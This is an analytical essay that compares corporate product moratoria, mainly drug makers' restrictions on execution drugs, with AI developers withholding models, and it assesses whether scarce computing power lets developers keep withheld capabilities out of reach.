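# What Corporate Product Moratoria Teach About AI Developers Withholding Capabilities

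## What companies withhold and how to compare industries

A product moratorium is a company's public decision not to sell or release a product it could supply, for a set time or indefinitely. Drug makers, a seed company, gun retailers and sellers of face-recognition software have made roughly this kind of decision. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now do so too, withholding voice-cloning tools, the files outsiders would need to run a model themselves, and sometimes a whole model. Enough years have passed since the older decisions to see whether they lasted, so they are useful evidence of how the newer ones will fare, provided the industries are alike in the ways that matter.

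Several other measures are often called moratoria. An end-use restriction bars certain buyers or uses of a product that the company otherwise sells. A delay postpones something the company still intends to supply. A recall takes back units that customers already have. A legal ban comes from a legislature, regulator or city council and binds everyone in its jurisdiction. A company cannot end a ban, though it can end its own moratorium at any time. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas distinguishes delay from restraint, a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely from development, or at least from deployment.

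### Four older cases

Some US states execute prisoners with drugs that hospitals use every day, such as the sedative midazolam and the anaesthetic propofol. In May 2016 Pfizer said it would keep seven of its products out of executions. The New York Times described the company as the last open-market source of execution drugs, according to the public radio station WFAE (2016). By then, all 25 makers with US regulatory approval for potential execution drugs had declared their opposition to this use, Dyer reported in *Pfizer blocks sales of its drugs for executions* (2016).

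Sterile-seed technology, nicknamed "Terminator", would have produced crops whose seeds do not grow, so farmers could not save part of a harvest for planting. In *Open Letter From Monsanto CEO Robert B. Shapiro*, Shapiro (1999) promised the president of the Rockefeller Foundation that Monsanto, a large American seed company, would not commercialise the technology.

In February 2018, after a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, the sporting-goods chain Dick's stopped selling assault-style rifles in all its stores and refused to sell any gun to customers under 21. Walmart stopped selling handgun ammunition the following year.

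In one week of June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three technology companies restricted or stopped offering face recognition. According to Smart Cities Dive, a trade news site, Amazon barred police from using its Rekognition software for one year, and Microsoft barred them from using its software until laws regulated the technology. IBM stopped offering general-purpose face recognition to anyone.

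The word "moratorium" fits only some of these decisions. It fits IBM's exit and a retailer's decision to stop selling a type of rifle, but refusing to sell to customers under 21 is an end-use restriction. Amazon's one-year "moratorium" on Rekognition was also an end-use restriction, with an expiry date, because Amazon kept selling the product to other customers, including groups that search for missing children. Pfizer's policy was an end-use restriction too. Its *Position on Use of Our Products in Lethal Injections* (2016) kept all seven drugs on sale but limited which wholesalers and other buyers could get them.

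Monsanto's promise is a borderline case under the definition for another reason. The company was giving up a product it could not yet have supplied. Shapiro wrote that Monsanto did not yet own any sterile-seed technology, and that the version it expected to acquire was at least five years from any sale. Monsanto also held patents on other ways of protecting its seeds, which would leave the seeds fertile. In the same letter, Shapiro promised only to delay using these until a public review had ended and the company had answered the concerns raised in the review.

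San Francisco and Oakland had already passed bans on face recognition when Amazon acted. A city ban applies regardless of the vendor, whereas Amazon's promise covered only Amazon. But bans also have problems. San Francisco, for example, had to amend its ban so that city employees could use devices, such as Apple's, that unlock by recognising a face.

### How developers make and supply an AI model

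The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which summarises the research for governments, describes how developers build a general-purpose model. The model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between two units has a weight, a number that records the connection's strength. The developer runs examples through the network, and whenever the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model.

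Most of this happens in pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The computing power used to train or run a model is called compute. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for instance by having people rate its answers and rewarding it for the better ones. The developer then adds the parts that turn the model into a product, such as a chat window, web access, and filters that block harmful requests or replies. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few firms can produce frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

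Users of a closed model have no access to its weights. They type into an app, or their software sends requests through a programming interface (an API), and the developer's servers return an answer. Users therefore depend on the developer for every request, and the developer can monitor this traffic, change the model overnight or close an account. Other developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese firm DeepSeek did with R1. Anyone who has downloaded one of these open-weight models can keep running it without anything further from the developer.

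That difference determines whether a company can recall a model. It can withdraw a model from its own servers at once, but it cannot recall downloaded weights, as Bengio and colleagues stress. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which stops many casual users, but copies on private machines remain and people can repost them.

A model is in general release when any paying customer or member of the public can use it, and under restricted access when only users approved by the developer can. Some developers move from restricted access to general release in steps, a practice known as staged release, and look for faults while the group of users is still small.

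### Four things a developer can withhold

A developer can hold back before a model exists by not starting a training run. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, did this in November 2026, when it put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the security around its weights and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). A forum post that quotes the announcement, StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), uses "paused" in its title, while the news agency story, ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), uses "delays". "Delay" is more accurate because Anthropic named January as the starting month, and its chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable",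 though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

OpenAI also interrupted training in 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said a security breach had forced the company to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A forced pause is weak evidence of what a firm would do by choice. Customers did not lose a product that was already available in either case, and the closest earlier parallel is probably Monsanto's promise about seeds it did not yet have.

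Once a model exists, its developer can keep the weights and sell access to the model as a service, as OpenAI did with GPT-5 and Anthropic did with Claude 4. This is roughly like a drug maker administering its drug only in its own clinics. The company still earns money from the product, so it gives up much less than it would by refusing to sell. It can also change its mind later, which a developer can't do after publishing the weights.

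A developer can also withhold general release, either by keeping the model entirely to itself, as Google did with Flamingo, or by admitting only approved users. In 2025 an unreleased experimental OpenAI model solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad at gold-medal level, so the public could know of an ability that it had no way to use. Withholding general release is the form that best fits the definition of a product moratorium, because the model is finished and the company could sell it.

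The last option is to release the model but suppress one ability. Developers do this with safeguards, which include training the model to decline certain requests (refusal training), filters, account checks and monitoring. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. Safeguards resemble an end-use restriction such as Pfizer's. But Pfizer's policy restricts who can buy, while a filter checks what the user asks for and refuses a forbidden question even from an approved customer.

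### When an analogy carries over

Arguments about AI policy rely heavily on analogies. *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* describes many that people both use and dispute, including the comparison with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews that comparison and notes that such analogies can warn against past mistakes or widen the range of policies people are willing to consider, even when they supply no template. It also cites an objection from Zaidi and Dafoe that the nuclear age happened only once, and a single case is weak evidence for a general rule. Corporate moratoria provide several cases from several industries, but those industries differ from one another, and from AI, in many ways.

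Counting similarities does not solve that problem. An argument by analogy infers that if two things are alike in known respects, a further feature of one probably belongs to the other too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) illustrates how this can fail with an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. Among swans, "has the same colour as" follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with" does among line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but this gives us no reason to think congruent line segments do, because the shared logic has nothing to do with why swans flock.

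The philosopher Mary Hesse therefore required a causal link between the features two things share and the further feature one wants to carry over from one to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this a little too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory and correctly predicted from them that metal points would attract lightning, although he had no causal account linking those properties to the attraction. Paul Bartha's later version requires a clear connection, in the first case, between the known similarities and the further feature. It also requires reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the second case, with no critical difference between the cases to prevent it.

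For moratoria the connection is nearly always causal, so the test is fairly concrete. An analyst can identify a force that made an older moratorium hold, such as a shortage of other suppliers, work out which conditions that force needed, and check whether AI meets them. If one condition is missing, the older case lends no support on that point, however many other similarities remain. But the missing condition does not prove that an AI developer's moratorium would fail, since it might hold for some other reason.

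Pfizer's drug restrictions are a poor model for licence restrictions on downloadable AI, because Pfizer can enforce its terms through repeat purchases. It sells seven drugs widely under terms that forbid their use in executions. A prison that has used its supply must buy more through a distribution network that Pfizer has promised to monitor and to correct when it finds violations, as America Magazine reported. BLOOM, a language model from the BigScience research project, is also widely available under written terms that forbid certain uses, but anyone who downloads it can keep using it without returning to the supplier. Users of a model that stays on its developer's servers do, more or less, have to keep returning through a channel the developer can watch, so the comparison with Pfizer deserves a closer look there.

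Maas, writing on Verfassungsblog, argues that people remember the weapons states built and forget the ones they shelved, so restraint looks rarer than it was. Something similar must be true of companies, since some drop products without announcing it. The reasons for restraint are also hard to recover. Shapiro called the usefulness of sterile seeds "speculative" in the letter that gave them up, so it is hard to tell how much of the decision was due to principle and how much to a poor product.

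Maas's cases come mostly from governments and include atomic aircraft, radiological weapons and abandoned nuclear programmes. Holding back alone seems to have been easier when the payoff was distant and uncertain with nothing profitable to sell along the way, when a single institution controlled the technology, and when the public was averse to it. Maas judged in 2022 that these conditions were absent or weaker for AI. The first is absent now that developers sell each generation of models while they work on the next.

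### Kept promises and effective ones

People often confuse whether a company kept its promise with whether the users it refused went without the product. The first is about one company's conduct, while the second depends on other potential suppliers and on what substitutes those users will accept.

Pfizer could keep its promise on execution drugs without stopping any executions in Texas. It keeps the promise if none of the seven drugs its policy covers reaches an execution chamber. When Pfizer announced the policy, America Magazine carried a prediction that states determined to execute people would turn to pharmacies willing to go against their profession's ethical standards. Texas had been doing something close to that since 2013, using pentobarbital, which is not one of the seven drugs, from pharmacies that mix medicines to order.

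The opposite mistake is to call a moratorium effective when the users it refused would not have had the product anyway. Farmers never got sterile seeds from Monsanto, but if the technology would have failed regardless, the company's promise not to sell them deserves little of the credit.

When an AI developer delays a training run, there is no refused customer to track, so the second question becomes whether the capability reached the world later than it otherwise would have. Anthropic can keep its promise just by waiting until January. Whether that delays the arrival of a model of that strength depends largely on its competitors, and in the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

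## Control of a scarce supply: execution drugs

In 2009 nearly every American state that used lethal injection depended on one company for the drug that made prisoners unconscious. The method dates from 1977, when Jay Chapman, then Oklahoma's chief medical examiner, chose three drugs to be injected in sequence: sodium thiopental, an anaesthetic; pancuronium bromide, which paralyses the body; and potassium chloride, which stops the heart. Most other states copied this method. Correctional News' *Hospira Scraps Lethal Injection Drug* (2011) reported that 34 of the 35 states with lethal injection used thiopental and that Hospira, of Lake Forest, Illinois, was its only American manufacturer.

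### From thiopental to Pfizer

The shortage began in the summer of 2009, when Hospira suspended production of thiopental after another company stopped making the active ingredient, according to Marris's *Death-Row Drug Dilemma*. Hospira had already been telling every state that it objected to the use of its drug in executions, but this made no difference while prisons could still buy it. The company planned to restart production at a plant near Milan. Reprieve, a London group that campaigns for prisoners, lobbied the Italian government, according to The Intercept's *Pfizer’s Death Penalty Ban Highlights the Black Market in Execution Drugs*, and the government demanded an assurance that no thiopental from the plant would be used in an execution. Hospira could not give that assurance because it did not control who bought the drug further down the supply chain. On 21 January 2011 it stopped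 making thiopental for anyone. The drug had accounted for less than a quarter of one per cent of its sales.

Hospira's exit fits the definition of a product moratorium better than Pfizer's later policy does, but it is weaker evidence of restraint. The company feared liability in Italy, said it dropped the drug "with regret", and stopped supplying hospitals as well as prisons.

States looked for thiopental abroad, and Arizona, California and Georgia got it from Dream Pharma, a wholesaler that rented space at the back of a London driving school. Britain banned exports of the drug to the United States in November 2010, and federal drug agents seized Georgia's stock. The Center for Public Integrity reported that a federal judge blocked further imports in 2012 because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, had let thiopental in without following its own procedures. Hospira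 could not have kept thiopental scarce without these actions by governments and courts.

By then Oklahoma had switched to pentobarbital, a sedative that doctors use for severe seizures, and other states followed. Pentobarbital also had a single American supplier, the Danish company Lundbeck. Lundbeck wrote to 16 states asking them not to use the drug in executions, but they ignored the request. The company was getting bad press, including an open letter in *The Lancet* from doctors "appalled" at its inaction. On 1 July 2011, five months after first learning of the use, it announced that it would check every order and refuse those from prisons in states that were carrying out executions (Lundbeck 2011). In December it sold its rights to the drug to Akorn, an Illinois company, which agreed in writing not to sell it for executions.

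States then tried other drugs, and manufacturers restricted those too. The Marshall Project's *Controlled Substances* (2015) reports that when Indiana said in 2014 that it would use the anaesthetic Brevital, the drug's maker, Par, rewrote its contracts with all its wholesalers. In 2015, after court papers showed that Alabama planned to execute people with Akorn's version of the sedative midazolam, Akorn offered prisons a full refund for any stock they returned.

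Pfizer acquired several execution drugs when it bought Hospira in 2015. Hospira had already barred their use in executions, so WHYY's *Pfizer says it’s blocking use of drugs for lethal injections* described the immediate impact of Pfizer's May 2016 announcement that it would block such use as limited. The announcement mattered because Pfizer was the last of the 25 approved makers that Dyer counted as opposed.

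### How a drug maker controls resale

A manufacturer that simply sells a drug soon loses track of it. The American supply chain has dozens of wholesalers and thousands of retailers, and a drug may change hands several times before it reaches a patient. Lundbeck's drug reached prisons even though the company had never sold to one directly.

Manufacturers can control the supply of execution drugs partly because there are so few of them. A prison that wants a factory-made version of a particular drug can buy from only one or two companies, and new ones are slow to appear. Hospira already had customers for thiopental and years of experience making it, yet it failed to restart production in about 17 months. No other company stepped in, probably because the drug earned so little.

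The maker then uses fewer middlemen. Lundbeck went from several distributors to one, Cardinal Health, which shipped straight to hospitals and treatment centres. Pfizer's selected wholesalers and other direct buyers promise in writing not to resell to prisons for executions. Par's contracts forbade such resale and also barred sales to any other wholesaler that might resell to prisons for that purpose.

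Companies also bind the final buyers with written promises. Lundbeck's customers had to sign a form stating that the drug was for their own use and that they would not pass it on without the company's written permission. Pfizer requires government buyers to certify that they will use the drugs only for patients with a medical prescription. Lundbeck went furthest by reviewing each order before shipping it.

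A distributor that breaks Pfizer's rules risks a lawsuit for breach of contract and the loss of its right to sell any Pfizer medicine, Robert Dunham of the Death Penalty Information Center, a non-profit that tracks executions, told Reuters in Scientific American's *Pfizer Ban on Lethal Drug Sales Complicates Executions in 20 States*. Few wholesalers would risk that much to sell a few vials of midazolam.

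Drug companies already used these distribution controls to prevent counterfeiting, or to keep drugs that cause birth defects away from pregnant women. Having them in place made it practical to refuse prisons without cutting off hospitals, which Hospira had not managed to do with thiopental.

### Five conditions for a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a stage of supply that every user depends on and few suppliers control. For AI, the usual candidate is computing power. The drug makers' experience suggests that a company can use a chokepoint to shut out a particular buyer when five conditions hold.

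1. *Few suppliers.* Everyone able to serve the refused buyer has to refuse, and that is only feasible with a short list. Reprieve had worked with some two dozen companies by the time Pfizer acted. In Reprieve's *Helping pharmaceutical companies stop their medicines being used to kill*, the group warned the remaining manufacturers that states would make them their "go-to" suppliers.
2. *Slow entry.* If a newcomer can start selling within weeks, the refusal just hands it a customer.
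3. *Ownership by the firm that restrains itself.* Pfizer had no say over pentobarbital, which it does not make. Ownership can also change hands, which is why Lundbeck needed a promise from Akorn when it sold the drug.
4. *Buyers the seller can identify at the sale.* A prison department is easy to tell from a hospital if it orders in its own name. Hospira lost its Italian plant because it could not tell where its drug would end up.
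5. *No close substitute.* A substitute is another product, supplier or method that serves the user who was refused. Rival sellers of the same drug already come under few suppliers and slow entry, so what matters here is other drugs and other ways of killing.

All five conditions are probably necessary to shut a buyer out completely. A company that meets only some of them can still make the buyer wait or pay more.

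### Which conditions gave way

The lack of a close substitute was the first condition to fail. Oklahoma was already executing people with pentobarbital when Hospira announced that it would stop making thiopental. How close a substitute has to be depends on the user's standards, and prisons had low standards. No one had tested midazolam for executions, and doctors never give it at the doses Oklahoma used. The Supreme Court approved it anyway in June 2015 because the prisoners had to show that the drug was dangerous. Switching still took time because many states had to review their procedures and then defend the new drug in court.

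Next, the sellers became less able to identify buyers. Arizona was ordering pentobarbital in 2010, before Lundbeck had any controls, and other states stockpiled it. The drug keeps for about 18 months, so when Lundbeck announced a restriction in July 2011, some prisons had enough to last well into 2012. Texas had enough that year for all seven of its scheduled executions.

Some later supplies still reached prisons despite the controls. Virginia got two Mylan drugs from Cardinal Health, the wholesaler Lundbeck had picked as its sole distributor, according to the Death Penalty Information Center. Arkansas had a paralytic made by a Pfizer subsidiary, and the state kept the supplier secret. In 2014, a Louisiana hospital sent prison officials 20 vials of a painkiller without knowing what they were for.

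Secrecy laws made such leaks hard to trace, and a manufacturer cannot punish a distributor it cannot identify. Georgia's law, passed in March 2013, classified the identity of anyone who makes or supplies execution drugs as a "confidential state secret", and about a dozen states had similar laws by 2016. States said the laws protected suppliers from violence. The Intercept found little evidence of such a threat in Texas, only a strongly worded letter to a pharmacy and a blog post with a picture of an exploding head. More recently, CBS News' *Tennessee moves to prevent Christa Pike's attorneys from examining drug* reports that after Pike survived two doses of pentobarbital in September 2026, the state tried to stop her lawyers from examining the drug, arguing that this would reveal the supplier.

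Slow entry stopped protecting the manufacturers once states turned, as Texas had, to compounding pharmacies, which make drugs to order under much looser rules than drug factories. The count of 25 approved makers excludes these pharmacies. Many of them also refused to supply execution drugs. Alabama approached about 30, and all of them declined. The Texas pharmacy that supplied pentobarbital in 2013 asked for its drugs back after its name became public. But a state needs only one willing seller. The Death Penalty Information Center reports that another Texas pharmacy, Rite Away, made pentobarbital for the prison system during a period when the state carried out more than 20 executions.

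States have paid heavily for such supplies. Idaho officials flew to Utah and Washington on private planes with thousands of dollars in cash to buy drugs from pharmacies, according to KFF Health News. California told the public that drugs would cost $4,193 per execution, but internal records listed one pharmacy's price as $133,080 or more. Indiana paid $275,000 for six vials of pentobarbital in October 2026. The prisoner's lawyers, quoted in *Indiana executes murderer with drug linked to pharmacy facing state probe* (Rahman, 2026), say a hospital would have paid $9,000. They used a badly redacted invoice to identify the seller as a pharmacy facing suspension of its licence. If they are right, the manufacturers' refusal raised the price about thirtyfold but did not prevent the state from getting the drug.

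Some states that could not find drugs changed the method of execution. Louisiana had gone 15 years without an execution because it could not get drugs, then killed a man with nitrogen gas in 2025 (Death Penalty Focus, *14 people have been executed in eight states so far this year*). South Carolina had stopped executions for the same reason. It had found pentobarbital by 2023 after years of searching (The Intercept, 2024), and in 2025 it also used a firing squad.

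The makers' ownership of their products and their agreement with one another lasted much better. Two companies, Hikma and Sagent, now make pentobarbital in the United States. Both object to its use in executions, and Hikma has written to states every year for eight years to remind them of its objection. Even so, the Death Penalty Information Center notes that some of the vials Texas bought in 2024 carried the kind of expiry date that factories print, which suggests that manufactured stock is still getting through.

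### What the number of executions can show

The annual totals up to 2025 come from the Death Penalty Information Center's *Facts About the Death Penalty* (2026). *Map of States With Most Executions* (Miller and Mesa, 2026), published after two executions on 19 November, reports 153 executions since the start of 2022, and the figure for 2026 follows from that count.

| Year | Executions | Year | Executions | Year | Executions |
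|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 52 | 2015 | 28 | 2021 | 11 |
| 2010 | 46 | 2016 | 20 | 2022 | 18 |
| 2011 | 43 | 2017 | 23 | 2023 | 24 |
| 2012 | 43 | 2018 | 25 | 2024 | 25 |
| 2013 | 39 | 2019 | 22 | 2025 | 47 |
| 2014 | 35 | 2020 | 17 | 2026 | 39 (to 19 November) |

The U.S. Army's *Army Carries Out Lawful Sentence of Condemned Prisoner Nidal Hasan* (2026) announced a 5 December execution by firing squad at Fort Hood. That execution brings the total for 2026 to at least 40.

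Reprieve claimed that the controls had stopped states from buying the traditional execution drugs, and that some states had stopped executing prisoners as a result. The fall from 52 executions in 2009 to 20 in 2016 seems consistent with this claim. Bergs (2017), in *Execution by . . . Heroin?*, also wrote that court-ordered executions had become very difficult for states, and quoted an Arkansas attorney general who said he had done everything he could.

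But executions had already fallen from 98 in 1999 to 37 in 2008, while Hospira was still supplying thiopental. Death sentences also fell, from a peak of 325 in 1986 to 23 in 2025. Part of the later decline in executions was also unrelated to drug supply. For example, the attorney general suspended federal executions on 1 July 2021, pending the review that became the Department of Justice's *Review of the Federal Execution Protocol Addendum and Manner of Execution Regulations* (2025). Executions did not visibly drop after Pfizer's announcement either, and the totals for the next three years were all slightly higher than the one for 2016.

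The recent rise in executions is also hard to interpret, because much of it came from Florida. The state carried out 19 of the 47 executions in 2025 and 20 of the 39 in 2026 up to 19 November. The Death Penalty Information Center's *New Report Examines Florida’s Unprecedented Execution Pace and Trends in 2025* points out that Florida's governor alone signs death warrants, whereas courts and prosecutors set execution dates in most states. Outside Florida there were 28 executions in 2025, not many more than the year before. The rise is therefore little evidence of whether drugs became easier to get across the country, but it does show that a determined state can get them. Florida still uses three drugs, and in 2016 Reuters had listed it among the states that Pfizer's ban would hamper.

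The totals therefore rule out the claim that united opposition from approved manufacturers would end lethal injection. They can't show how many executions would have taken place if the manufacturers had kept selling, because politics, court rulings and the number of condemned prisoners all changed over the same years. The effect of lawsuits is especially hard to separate from that of the shortage, since many concerned the untested drugs that states adopted because of it.

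Individual states are better evidence. In 2015 Ohio postponed all executions until at least 2017, saying it could not get the drugs, and the drugs in its protocol were on Pfizer's list the following year. Ohio's total executions rose from 53 in May 2016 to 56 in May 2026, while the total in Texas, which uses pharmacy-made pentobarbital, rose from 537 to 600. Ohio now has a formal moratorium on executions, so the drug makers' controls cannot explain the whole gap, but Reprieve's claim looks right for the years when Ohio had execution dates set and no drugs.

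## Does scarce computing power give AI developers similar control?

The drug makers had leverage because prisons could not easily get the same drugs elsewhere. The equivalent argument for AI rests on computing power and has three steps.

1. Training a frontier model takes a vast amount of compute.
2. Only a few firms have that much.
3. If those firms hold back a capability, nobody else can get it.

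The first two claims are mostly true on the day a model appears. But the conclusion is wrong for a firm acting alone, partly because the leading developers rent most of their compute from other companies, and partly because the compute needed for any given capability falls fast.

### Who controls the supply of compute

AI developers depend on several industries for computing power. The first makes the machines that print circuits on silicon. The most advanced chips require extreme-ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells commercially. Very few factories can make those chips, chiefly TSMC's in Taiwan, with Samsung of South Korea some way behind. A newcomer to either business would need many years and billions of dollars. Few suppliers and slow entry by new competitors, two of the conditions the drug makers relied on, therefore hold better here than they did for thiopental.

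The next stage is chip design, where Nvidia is the largest seller. Google is the main exception to the industry's dependence on Nvidia. It holds about 25% of all the AI compute sold since 2022, and around three-quarters of that comes from chips it designed itself, according to *Who owns the world's compute?* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI. Chips that Google both designed and owns therefore make up nearly a fifth of the world total. The other big cloud companies rely mainly on Nvidia. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia's four or five largest customers brought in about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026.

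Most of the chips then go into data centres owned by a few large companies. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five AI developers were using at the end of 2025, in units equal to one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. The central estimates are 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). These figures are rough, and DeepMind's, for example, could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

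OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware. They rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialist cloud firm. The biggest difference from the drug makers is that those companies owned their products and could write resale terms into every contract. Anthropic cannot tell Amazon whom to serve with Amazon's chips. If Anthropic gave up some of its rented capacity in order to hold back, Amazon could rent the same machines to a competitor.

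Compute already moves between rivals in this way. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, and part of a second data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A few months earlier, xAI had been using those chips to compete with Anthropic.

Google comes closest to the drug makers' position, since it designs chips, owns data centres and trains frontier models. But about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic and OpenAI. To keep a capability scarce, Google would have to refuse to rent out chips as well as withhold its own model. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly interested in owning compute, and Epoch AI notes that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026.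 A developer that owned its machines could leave them idle without a cloud provider renting them to someone else, but it still couldn't control how other companies used theirs.

A chip or cloud company could refuse a buyer much as Pfizer did, but it would be withholding its main product, possibly from one of its largest customers.

According to the same Epoch AI analysis, the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest ran smaller developers' models, image and video generators, robotics, and the systems that choose what people see on social media. The leaders' share may grow. In Epoch AI's deliberately simple projection, two companies that start with 20% of the world's compute, and whose compute grows a third faster than the world total, hold about 80% within five years. That would greatly strengthen the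 claim that only a few firms have enough compute, but those firms would not necessarily own the chips they use.

### Why the barrier keeps moving

Making thiopental required much the same equipment in 2011 as in 2009, but the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls considerably in two years because developers keep finding better training methods.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured how fast. They first put 179 models on a single capability scale, using their scores on 38 tests. They then related each model's capability, C, to the number of arithmetic operations used in training it, F:

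C = k × log F + b

Here k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the training methods. When b rises, the same capability takes fewer operations. Ho and colleagues estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The exponential of 0.297/0.168 is roughly six, so on this estimate a capability needs about one-sixth as much training compute each year as it did the year before.

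Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ operations and then decides not to release it. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. At 40% of that rate, training the model takes about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days. The table shows how much compute another developer would need to train an equally capable model later.

| Yearly efficiency gain | At the start | After one year | After two years |
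|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ operations (29,000 H100s for 100 days) | 10²⁶ (29,000) | 10²⁶ (29,000) |
| Sixfold (central estimate) | 10²⁶ (29,000) | 1.7 × 10²⁵ (4,800) | 2.8 × 10²⁴ (800) |
| Fiftyfold | 10²⁶ (29,000) | 2 × 10²⁴ (580) | 4 × 10²² (12) |

The top and bottom rows are the ends of the range that Ho and colleagues report, which is wide enough to include almost no progress. Most of the uncertainty comes from k. Estimates based on the first two Llama families give gains of about fivefold and fourfold a year, while the estimate based on Llama 3.1 is twentyfold, which Ho and colleagues are inclined to distrust. The most reasonable guess is near the middle row. Ho and colleagues also had to assume that methods improve at the same rate for small and large training runs, because they had too little data to check.

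The second caveat, which matters more for moratoria, is that the sixfold figure describes developers at the frontier, who know the best methods. A follower gets the full benefit only if it learns those methods from publications or from staff who change jobs, or discovers them independently. A developer that withholds a model can also keep its training methods secret, which probably slows followers more than withholding the model alone would.

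Growth in the supply of chips, like better methods, makes a withheld capability easier to match. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Combined with a sixfold annual efficiency gain, this growth cuts the share of the world's compute required for a given capability about twentyfold a year. Over the 17 months that Hospira spent failing to restart thiopental production, efficiency gains alone would cut the compute needed to match a withheld model nearly thirteenfold, at the central estimate.

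Recent disclosures suggest that the computing barrier was always lower than outsiders thought. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, revealed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that some of those models set new performance records, and Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) says the total includes post-training and quotes Kaplan's remark that many of the models "used considerably less".

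On the terms above, a run of 10²⁶ operations would have occupied about 2.4% of the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, and less than 0.2% of the world's working supply. The compute outside the five largest developers could in theory have supported more than 250 such runs at once. A shortage of chips did not stop its owners from training frontier models, but most of the compute was busy with other work and scattered over many sites, and few of them had the staff to do so.

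"Most" allows for exceptions. The forum user Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Kaplan's statement is consistent with larger training runs for Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. As an illustration, Nesov put Fable 5.0 at 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A developer is most likely to withhold its strongest models, so the barrier around them may be a few times higher than the general figure suggests. At a sixfold yearly gain, a barrier three times higher lasts about seven months longer.

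### Leading, catching up and running a finished model

The argument from scarce compute is plausible partly because people use "compute" for several different costs. Getting to a capability first is by far the most expensive. Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026. Much of this money pays for experiments that lead nowhere. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than the final training of models. The 10²⁶ operations behind a finished Claude model are therefore a small part of the cost of staying in the lead.

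Very few firms can pay that, so a leader that stopped would remove one of the few that could develop a new capability first. But the others are close behind. In the data that Ho and colleagues used, the ten best models came from several companies and were within about 0.2 units of one another on a scale where the frontier moved 0.55 units a year, a gap of roughly four months.

Catching up takes less compute because the follower can wait for the amount needed to fall. The sixfold estimate suggests that a developer with one-tenth of the leader's training compute, and equally good methods, reaches the leader's present capability about 15 months later. If its compute also grows 3.3-fold a year, the wait shortens to about nine months. Open-weight models trailed the leaders by only four months in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). So their developers either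 had more than a tenth of the leaders' compute or had found ways to catch up that took less compute than training from scratch.

Running a finished model requires its own computing power, and the amount grows with the number of users. One copy of a large model fits on a small group of chips, but serving about a billion people took roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Demand seems to be growing even faster, and the price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in the early months of 2026.

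How much a shortage of compute protects people therefore depends on what the refused user wants to do. Users with modest needs are hard to shut out, as were the prisons that settled for midazolam. A criminal who wants to break into one company's network may need only one copy of a capable model for a few days. But a government that wants a hundred thousand AI researchers working in parallel needs several large data centres, which are hard to hide or improvise.

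### Export controls and smuggled chips

The United States government has made the most serious attempt to use computing power as a chokepoint, by restricting sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies. Unlike any developer, it can bind every American seller at once, and its rules also reach some foreign factories. The controls still depend on sellers knowing who the real buyer is, which was one of the first conditions to fail in the market for execution drugs.

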